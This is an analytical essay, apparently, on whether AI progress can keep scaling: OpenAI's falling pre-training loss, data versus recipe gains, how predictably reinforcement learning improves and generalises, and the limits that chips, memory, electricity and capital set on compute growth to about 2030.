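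*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. These losses correspond to the model giving the correct token an average probability of 37%, 40%, 47% and about 50%. The losses are lower than Hoffmann's mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary text, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

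Most of the fall is recent. In their METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the graph. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

As Mowshowitz reads the graph, OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so the doubters were partly right. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the progress in those years came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. The graph plots loss against time, so it would also have a flat stretch if OpenAI had spent its extra compute elsewhere, for example on RL or on cheaper models. The flat stretch therefore does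 not show that scaling had stopped working.

For the same reason, the steep stretch since February doesn't show that more compute lowered the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as proof that pre-training still yields gains, but would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that graph, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of bigger runs from the effects of better data and methods. All three would help the company, but only gains from bigger runs would test the scaling law.

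The shape of the graph may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so a better model can show the same loss per token. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI did not correct for this, which could explain some of the flat stretch but not the fall in 2026. The researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact more generally. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. The sample is also all code, so a company could lower this loss by training on more code without improving the model equally at everything else.

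It is also hard to judge how impressive the fall is, because nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki acknowledges this in the post. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove about 44% of the loss above it and, on a curve with Hoffmann's published exponents, take about 40 times the compute, which would be astonishing progress for one year. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall would remove only 15% and take about three times the compute, which would be routine.

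Even a perfect measure of pre-training would miss much of recent progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) compares openly released reasoning models whose base models had equal loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, open models would have improved about half as fast with no improvement in pre-training loss. Ivanov notes that closed frontier models could differ.

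### Better data and better methods

The constants in a scaling law describe one training recipe and one dataset. A better recipe or cleaner data lowers the curve, so reaching the same loss takes less compute. Researchers express this saving as a compute multiplier. A new method that needs a quarter of the compute to match an old one has a multiplier of 4.

People usually call these gains "algorithmic progress", which suggests new network designs. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the name is misleading because most of the gains come from data, while noting some signs that real algorithmic changes were beginning to matter more. Han and Patel (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using somewhere between tens of thousands and a hundred thousand dollars of compute, by Patel's rough estimate.

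For each year from 2019 to 2025, Han and Patel picked one published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. They then trained models from scratch on combinations of recipe and dataset, using five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, and looked for the best model size in each case. They could not fairly compare losses across models trained on different data, so they compared scores on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

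At 10^19 operations, the newest data gave a multiplier of 12.0 over the 2019 data, or about 1.51 times a year. The newest recipe gave a multiplier of 3.7 over the 2019 recipe, or about 1.24 times a year. Changing both together gave 1.57 times a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65.

Han and Patel describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains should not be multiplied together, since 12.0 times 3.7 is 44, while a gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. Either the gains overlap considerably or the measurements are too noisy to separate them well.

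The study's bigger weakness is its small scale. Chinchilla used almost 60,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in the study, and today's frontier models use far more than Chinchilla. Han and Patel think that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, whereas a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think that better recipes have mattered mainly by making huge runs possible, because they keep training stable and fit it into the available memory. A test at 10^19 operations would miss most of that benefit. One odd result was that the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

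The study shows that filtering accounted for a large share of the public progress in small-scale pre-training. Progress from filtering has an obvious limit, since most of the datasets are selections from the same crawl of the web. Patel has since also credited better synthetic data (training text that AI generates), but the study did not test it.

Other estimates of yearly progress are higher. Han and Patel cite an average estimate of 3x a year from Anson Ho, with an interval from 1.5x to 64x, and Amodei's 2025 guess was about 4x. Over six years, 3x a year would compound to more than 700x, compared with 15x in the Han and Patel experiment. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that similar-looking estimates often measure different things, such as the compute needed to train a model and the cost of running one.

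Some of the gap may come from improvements that help much only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design with an efficiency multiplier of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* suggests that a handful of such changes, together with better data, could explain most of the measured gains. If so, some of the progress that looks like a steady stream of new ideas comes from larger budgets, and it would slow if the budgets stopped growing.

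*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small company Magic, reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of about $0.5 million. Magic measured loss in bits per byte of text, which allows comparison between models with different tokenizers. But its results also show that returns shrink once the training recipe is fixed. Four models, each trained with roughly ten times the compute of the one before, had losses of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 on private code. The last step cost about $4 million and lowered the loss by 0.008, less than half the reduction from the previous step.

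## Does reinforcement learning improve as predictably?

Within a single training run, reinforcement learning (RL) improves almost as predictably. Researchers can fit a curve to the first half of a run and predict the second half quite well. It is much harder to tell from early results how high the curve will eventually go, and researchers still don't know how much training on checkable tasks improves a model at everything else.

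### One training step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training step. The model makes 16 separate attempts at each of 48 maths problems, or 768 in all. Each attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. A program checks the final answer and gives the attempt a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

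The algorithm then calculates each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the average reward for that problem from the attempt's reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is −0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. The algorithm shifts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The reward doesn't show which tokens mattered, so a false start in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the key insight. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

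Reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to generate attempts. In Khatri's standard runs, 64 of the 80 chips did this and the other 16 updated the weights.

### How much a reward can teach

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

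This equals one bit when p is 50%, but only about 0.08 bits when p is 1%, because failure is then almost certain. Patel pointed out in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that training at low success rates is also very noisy. If a model attempts a problem 16 times with a 1% success rate, there is an 85% chance that every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. A rare success then causes a sudden large change.

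Pre-training provides far more information than RL. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that each token offers the model about 3 bits for most of pre-training. One of Khatri's RL steps can use 11 million tokens and yields at most 768 bits, whereas 11 million tokens of pre-training would offer about 33 million bits. The gap widens as tasks get longer. An agent that writes a million tokens before it learns whether it succeeded gets at most a millionth of a bit per token.

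Ord warns that these numbers are only upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely is.

Beren Millidge builds a reply on this last point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He initially agreed with Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with how quickly RL works. RL often produces strong gains within ten steps, and a few hundred to a few thousand steps can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly. Millidge speculates that this is because the reward, though it supplies far fewer bits than pre-training, is nearly all signal about success at the task. Pre-training adjusts the weights to predict every token, and most of those adjustments are noise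 for someone who only wants the model to succeed at that task.

As evidence, Millidge notes that training a model to predict the tokens of its own successful attempts supplies more bits than RL but works less well. But RL also raises the probability of those tokens, so its advantage could come from what it learns from failed attempts.

Millidge accepts the bit counts themselves. Like Patel, he concludes from them that RL can change a model only slightly, so it works only on a model that already succeeds some of the time. Developers therefore add "mid-training", in which the model predicts text that resembles the target tasks, to raise the success rate before RL begins. Millidge also concedes that the reward signal, though relevant, may vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

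### The published curves

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that RL was showing the same scaling as pre-training. He said other companies had published results in which maths contest scores were log-linear in the length of training, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. He said Anthropic was seeing this too, on a wide variety of tasks.

Several published curves fit that description. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord read the figures off OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. On AIME, an American maths contest for school students, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. On another version of AIME, a 10,000-fold increase spanning both models raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Both gains are about 16 points per tenfold increase in compute. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed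 the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps.

But no score can pass 100%, so none of these lines can stay straight forever. Patel remarked in the same interview that RL had no publicly known scaling law. In fact, Khatri's team, most of whom did the work at Meta, had proposed one four months earlier:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

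R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. On a logarithmic compute axis, R follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). In its largest test, the team trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and compared its prediction with the rest of the run. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. The team also tried a power law like those used for pre-training. It predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to almost the same data, and 74% when the team left out the first 5,000 hours.

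The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. Calculating the network's final outputs more precisely raised the ceiling of one early recipe from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer attempts slowed early training but raised the ceiling. A much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute. A company whose run levels off can therefore improve performance further by changing the model or the recipe, although some recipes that outperformed others with little compute fell behind them with more.

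Past the midpoint, the distance left to the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/C^B, so Amodei is right that the mathematics resembles pre-training. But the speeds are very different. B was about 2 in one of Khatri's experiments, which means that doubling the compute eventually cuts the remaining distance to about a quarter. In pre-training, with Hoffmann's published constants, halving the loss above the floor takes a hundredfold increase in compute. Pass rates and losses aren't directly comparable, but a single RL run seems to make most of its gains quickly and then level off.

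Khatri's tests also extrapolated only about two to three times beyond the fitted compute, whereas pre-training forecasts have covered much larger jumps. The problems used for scoring came from the same collection as the training problems.

### A straight line or an S?

The early part of a run is a poor guide to its end, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the true curve is S-shaped, with a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 70%, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. A researcher who measures the scores at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 hours can draw a straight line exactly through all three, rising 8.3 points with each doubling of GPU-hours.

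| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Log-linear curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| 2,000 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 4,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 8,000 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 16,000 | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| 32,000 | 64.4% | 70.0% |
| 128,000 | 68.5% | 86.7% |
| 512,000 | 69.6% | 103.3% |

From 1,000 to 16,000 hours, the curves differ by at most 1.7 points. A gap this small is easy to miss, because the estimated ceiling alone varied by up to 1.5 points either way when Khatri's team ran the same recipe three times. The gap is 18 points at 128,000 hours, and at 512,000 hours the straight line predicts an impossible score.

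Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real training runs, which they describe in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba on 48,000 maths problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both kinds of curve fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. The team then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, but the mixed run levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. They also proved, for a simplified model of RL, that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range of compute. A company can therefore see log-linear gains for months without learning where they will stop.

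Whether RL improves predictably also depends on the measure. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers RL outside language models, reports that average reward did not improve smoothly. But an Elo rating, which is used to rank chess players and has no maximum, rose log-linearly with compute and allowed reliable forecasts up to a hundred times beyond the fitted range. Similarly, in Khatri's formula, if the score starts at 0% and the ceiling is 100%, the logarithm of the odds of success, R/(1 − R), follows a straight line against log compute. The same run can therefore look like steady progress on one graph and saturation on another. A ceiling of 65% would look like saturation on both graphs, because about a third of attempts would still fail.

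Pre-training loss also helps predict how well RL will work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with a lower pre-training loss consistently scored higher after the same amount of RL. The loss predicted scores after RL better than it predicted scores before RL. The first two premises of the insiders' case support each other, because improving the base model also improves the results of RL.

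### Training longer and thinking longer

A company can spend more compute on RL, which it pays for once, or let the finished model write more reasoning tokens before it answers, which it pays for at every use. OpenAI's launch charts for o1 showed both kinds of scaling, and Ord compared the slopes. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The RL line was half as steep, so the same gain would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ten times as much RL raised the score about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

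Ord then made a rougher comparison with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Two earlier studies suggested that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much thinking. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does for the same improvement, so matching one of these GPT steps would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

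Scaling RL was still cheap at first, because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, o1's RL brought the total training cost to 1.01 times the cost of pre-training, and ten times as much RL for o3 brought it to 1.1 times. OpenAI would have paid about 9% more for training and avoided having to triple the length of every answer. Scaling stops being cheap once RL costs as much as pre-training, which xAI suggested was the case for Grok 4 in July 2025. Another tenfold increase in RL then multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from scaling RL before further gains became expensive.

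The effects of RL and thinking time are hard to separate completely, because RL teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning productively. Ord estimates that Anthropic's first reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as the model before it, and that most of its improvement came from those extra tokens. If so, part of the gain that companies credit to training depends on extra tokens that customers pay for every time they use the model.

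Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the cost lasts. In April 2025, an OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, a newer model needed about 5 million to reach a similar score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. The savings may be smaller in practice than on benchmarks, because small models that imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

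Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure shaky. It depends on slopes that Ord read from a few points on charts whose axes mostly lacked numbers, and better algorithms can change the slope. In Khatri's comparison, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with a common older one, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. Doubling the slope would halve the number of factors of ten in Ord's result, so the 10,000-fold increase would become hundredfold and the millionfold increase would become thousandfold. That would still be expensive, but it would not require five years of the world's electricity, as Ord's version did.

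Ord's broader conclusion has held up less well than the arithmetic. Ord assumed that pre-training had stalled, which left longer thinking as the main way to turn compute into better performance. OpenAI's pre-training loss has since fallen rapidly, and RL can achieve more when it starts from a model with a lower loss. Ord may still be right that RL alone could not have delivered another GPT-sized step. But companies did not have to rely on RL alone, so the big gains of 2026 do not show that RL scales better than Ord thought.

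### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Even a predictable curve would matter little if a model improved only at the tasks it practised. Amodei argues that more varied practice should bring broader ability, as more varied text did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. He told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that it can't. He can imagine a bad outcome in which models master every checkable task and many of those skills carry over, but some uncheckable tasks remain out of reach.

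Ord expects RL to improve models less broadly than pre-training did. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. By contrast, training on thousands of subjects at once gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities that nobody had aimed for, which surprised even their makers. Ord predicts fewer such surprises as RL takes over from pre-training, so he expects a better score on a targeted benchmark to be weaker evidence of improvement at other tasks.

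Millidge's account lies between these two. He thinks that neither RL nor pre-training generalises far, and that pre-training only appears to because predicting ordinary text gives a model practice at a huge variety of small tasks. If he is right, Amodei's plan could work, but only if RL tasks become varied enough to provide similarly broad practice, and variety is much more expensive in RL. GPT-2's training text already existed on the web, whereas someone has to build each RL environment, which consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a check that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

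Money may not be enough. Patel argued in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can reset it and run it thousands of times in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand coding agents can each work on an identical copy of the same software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots practising at its checkout, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Patel thinks this helps explain why AI had improved much more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding.

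The comparison is suggestive, but Patel concedes that other things differ too. Models see much less good visual data in pre-training, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Developers can build replicas of programs such as Gmail and Slack for agents to practise in. Building these was slow, laborious work in June, but Patel expected rapid progress in computer use once AI could write accurate replicas itself.

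The argument is stronger for tasks that nobody can replicate. Winning a court case, building a company or getting a candidate elected takes months or years, depends on other people, and happens once. A developer can't rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech decided the result. Patel regards it as an open question whether enough practice on resettable tasks would prepare a model for these. Sutton has similar doubts about training skill by skill. Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones made Patel sceptical. Patel asks why skills would carry over from office tasks to founding a business if they don't carry over from short tasks to long ones.

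Experiments give mixed results on whether gains transfer to outside tests. In Khatri's runs, models trained on one collection of maths problems also improved steadily on AIME. But when the team used small batches of problems, scores on outside tests stagnated while scores on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising. A smooth scaling curve on held-out problems therefore doesn't show that a model is still improving on other tasks.

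Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same maths problems, then tested both on coding, planning, knowledge and general skills. Both improved at maths, but on many of the other tests one got better and the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not all its other abilities. RL still did some damage to other abilities, though less than training on worked solutions usually did.

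They explain this with a simplified account in which RL mostly changes how often a model uses each strategy it already knows. Suppose a model would approach a new kind of problem with algebra 20% of the time, by checking cases 30% of the time and by drawing a diagram 50% of the time. If training rewarded only algebra and checking cases, then in the extreme case RL would eliminate diagrams and leave the other two in the same proportion, at 40% and 60%. The model would become twice as likely to solve a new problem that needs algebra, but could no longer solve one that needs a diagram. Whether training carries over to new problems then depends on which strategies were rewarded on the practice tasks.

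The team's measurements partly support this. For each of 240 questions, they collected 16 answers from Qwen before the maths training and 16 after it. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy absent from the earlier 16. RL may have taught the model something new, but many of these strategies may simply have been rare before training, since a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

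Giving each model 1,024 attempts at a problem is a better test of whether RL adds abilities, because rare strategies have a chance to appear. On several maths tests, the RL-trained models beat the originals on the first attempt but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task Qwen could rarely do at first, maths training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. RL had made some problems solvable in practice that were not before, even if it did so by making a rare strategy common.

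None of this directly tests Amodei's claim about unverifiable work, because every benchmark that Cheng and colleagues used has a score. A direct test would be to train a model by RL only on checkable tasks, then have experts do a blind comparison of its research plans or fiction with the original model's. Amodei gave Patel no figures from such a comparison.

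## Can compute, data and spending keep growing fast enough?

Compute can probably keep growing at roughly its recent pace until about 2028, but not for much longer unless AI has started to transform the economy by then. The leading AI companies have been able to add computing power faster than the world as a whole because they started with a small share of it. Once they use most of it, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production does. Human-written text for training may run short at about the same time, but that looks like the smaller problem.

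### How fast compute has grown

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5x a year. Better chips account for most of the difference. Performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, which, combined with 3.5x growth in spending, would increase compute about 5.2x a year.

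Growth in compute can come from more chips, faster chips or longer training runs. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI attributed 40% to 48% of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, to more chips. The length of training runs has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year. With compute growing fivefold a year, these figures imply very roughly 2.1 times as many chips each year, each 1.7 times as fast and running for 1.4 times as long.

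Growth in the length of training runs will probably end first. Chips and methods improve during a long run, so beyond a certain length a company does better to wait and start a shorter run with the improved chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless companies add chips faster.

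Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the largest known estimate for any training run. The table starts from that figure and assumes a cost of $500 million, since Poleg's *Old/New* puts the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions. The first row continues Epoch AI's trends. The second assumes that compute grows 4x a year, roughly as OpenAI's total compute did in 2024 and 2025. The third assumes 2.5x, the growth in the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter. In the second and third rows, the growth factor for cost is the growth factor for compute divided by 1.49.

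| Compute growth per year | Operations, mid-2028 | Cost, mid-2028 | Operations, mid-2030 | Cost, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 6 × 10^28 | $21 billion | 1.6 × 10^30 | $260 billion |
| 4x | 3 × 10^28 | $10 billion | 5 × 10^29 | $70 billion |
| 2.5x | 8 × 10^27 | $2.4 billion | 5 × 10^28 | $7 billion |

These costs cover electricity and a share of the hardware's price, based on how much of its working life the run uses. Buying the hardware outright costs far more. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, enough electricity for roughly a million American homes, costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

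The 2028 figures are physically plausible. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. It could perform about 3.5 × 10^28 operations in nine months at 40% of its theoretical speed. That would be enough for the 2028 run in the second row, but only a little over half of what the run in the first row needs.

It is less clear that the largest runs are still growing fivefold. Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*) that pre-training Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. With the mix of chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, that would come to at most about 4 × 10^26 operations, slightly less than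 Grok 4 used. Newer chips could have done a few times more, so the run may have been on the trend or well below it.

His figure also suggests that companies could scale up their training runs without buying more compute. Anthropic had gigawatts of capacity, and Dylan Patel says that about half of a leading company's compute goes to research experiments, 40% to serving customers and only 10% to training the models it releases. A company that could put ten times as much of its capacity into one run would get the equivalent of almost a year and a half of growth at 5x a year. The difficulty is getting scattered clusters of chips to work together on a single model.

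### Taking a larger share

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Compute not used by these five went to smaller developers, openly released models, and other uses such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

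Suppose two companies together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they would have to slow down or get the whole industry to grow faster.

Dylan Patel expects this to happen sooner. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027. To keep tripling, they would need 70–80% of the new compute in 2028. He thinks they could get that much only by paying perhaps $25–50 million a year per megawatt, compared with the usual $10–15 million.

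OpenAI's own plans are more modest. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* reports that OpenAI told investors it would have 30 gigawatts of electrical capacity by 2030, up from 1.9 in 2025. Capacity would grow about 1.7x a year, compared with 3x in each of the previous two years. Better chips would make computing power grow faster than capacity, but OpenAI evidently did not promise investors that the recent pace would last.

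### Which limit comes first?

Memory and chip manufacturing are the tightest limits now. Capital probably becomes the main one around 2028, when the sums involved reach trillions of dollars a year.

**Electricity** shortages can delay particular sites but are unlikely to be what limits overall growth in compute. Companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, faster than the chip supply chain can expand. They can also afford to outbid other users for power, because energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing the frontier models in an older Epoch AI study. Getting permission to build may be harder, as Dylan Patel points to bans, moratoriums and proposed charges on data centres in several American states.

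**AI chips** combine processors with high-bandwidth memory, using advanced packaging to join them. Packaging was the first serious bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor manufacturing. AI companies can therefore get more processors by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but they mostly have to wait for new production to get more memory and packaging. Memory rose from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025 (Epoch AI).

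Later in the decade, processors could become a bottleneck too. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and Dylan Patel expects it to produce about 100 a year by 2030. Dwarkesh Patel found this hard to believe. About $6 billion of investment in chip factories supports an extra gigawatt of AI chips every year, and each gigawatt might earn $100 billion a year, so he thought somebody should pay for more machines. Dylan Patel agreed that somebody eventually will, but said the demand signal takes years to reach suppliers such as Carl Zeiss, which makes the machines' mirrors. He did not expect a big enough response in the next couple of years.

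He therefore forecasts that the world will add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. In February 2026, Amodei, who said he was doing the sums in his head, told Dwarkesh Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts that year and that the amount would roughly triple annually, reaching around 300 in 2029. His 2026 figure now looks too low, and his 2029 figure looks much too high unless chip production speeds up a lot.

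**Capital** has not held companies back much so far. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown by 23%. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Even so, Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, The Next Web (2026) reported.

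When spending on chips grows 1.7x a year and their performance per dollar grows 1.49x, new compute grows 2.5x a year, which is the rate Epoch AI measured. If spending could grow only as fast as operating cash flow, new compute would grow about 1.8x a year. To grow their compute 5x a year without taking a larger share of the world's supply, companies would have to increase spending about 3.4x a year.

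Companies can borrow to cover the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. About $34.5 billion of the debt was for Google-designed chips. Investors lent $24 billion of this at 5.75%, with the chip supplier Broadcom promising to cover much of any loss. They charged 8.5% on another $4.5 billion, which lacked that promise and would be repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit in the near term.

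That seems right for tens of billions of dollars, but it is weaker evidence about trillions, because the guarantors also depend on AI demand. If demand fell, Broadcom would have to honor its guarantees just as its own sales suffered. Dylan Patel's firm projects about $11 trillion of capital spending between 2024 and 2029, with roughly $5 trillion of it financed by debt. He guesses that Meta might pay 8% interest instead of 5–6%, and that other borrowers would pay more too.

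### Why a company can't buy for its own forecast

Amodei explains, by describing how Anthropic buys compute, why even a confident company limits how much it orders. At the beginning of 2026, Anthropic had roughly $10 billion in annualised revenue, which had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, its annualised revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic would have to decide well in advance whether to order $1 trillion a year of compute to match, and a five-year commitment would total $5 trillion.

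If Anthropic bought enough compute to serve tenfold annual revenue growth, it would owe $1 trillion a year. If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027. If the tenfold forecast were right but one year late, revenue would be $100 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion would not be enough, and that "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. Anthropic therefore bought enough compute to benefit from strong growth, but not enough to serve a full tenfold increase.

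Anthropic's caution left it short of compute within months. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have taken it to about $38 billion by the end of July, but it had reportedly reached $65 billion (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). To get compute quickly, it agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. Its spending was growing about 4x a year, and OpenAI's about 3x.

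How fast companies scale depends largely on the revenue they feel safe predicting a year or two ahead. Insiders' confidence in the technology doesn't translate directly into orders for compute, because a company can be right about the technology and still go bankrupt if revenue arrives later than expected. But when revenue beats expectations, the next round of orders can grow quickly.

Another reason for restraint, according to Amodei, is that the returns to compute are logarithmic. In his simplified example, a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute could raise the share used for training from 50% to 70%. This would increase its training compute only 1.4x, and the extra $20 billion might be worth more spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

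### Running out of text

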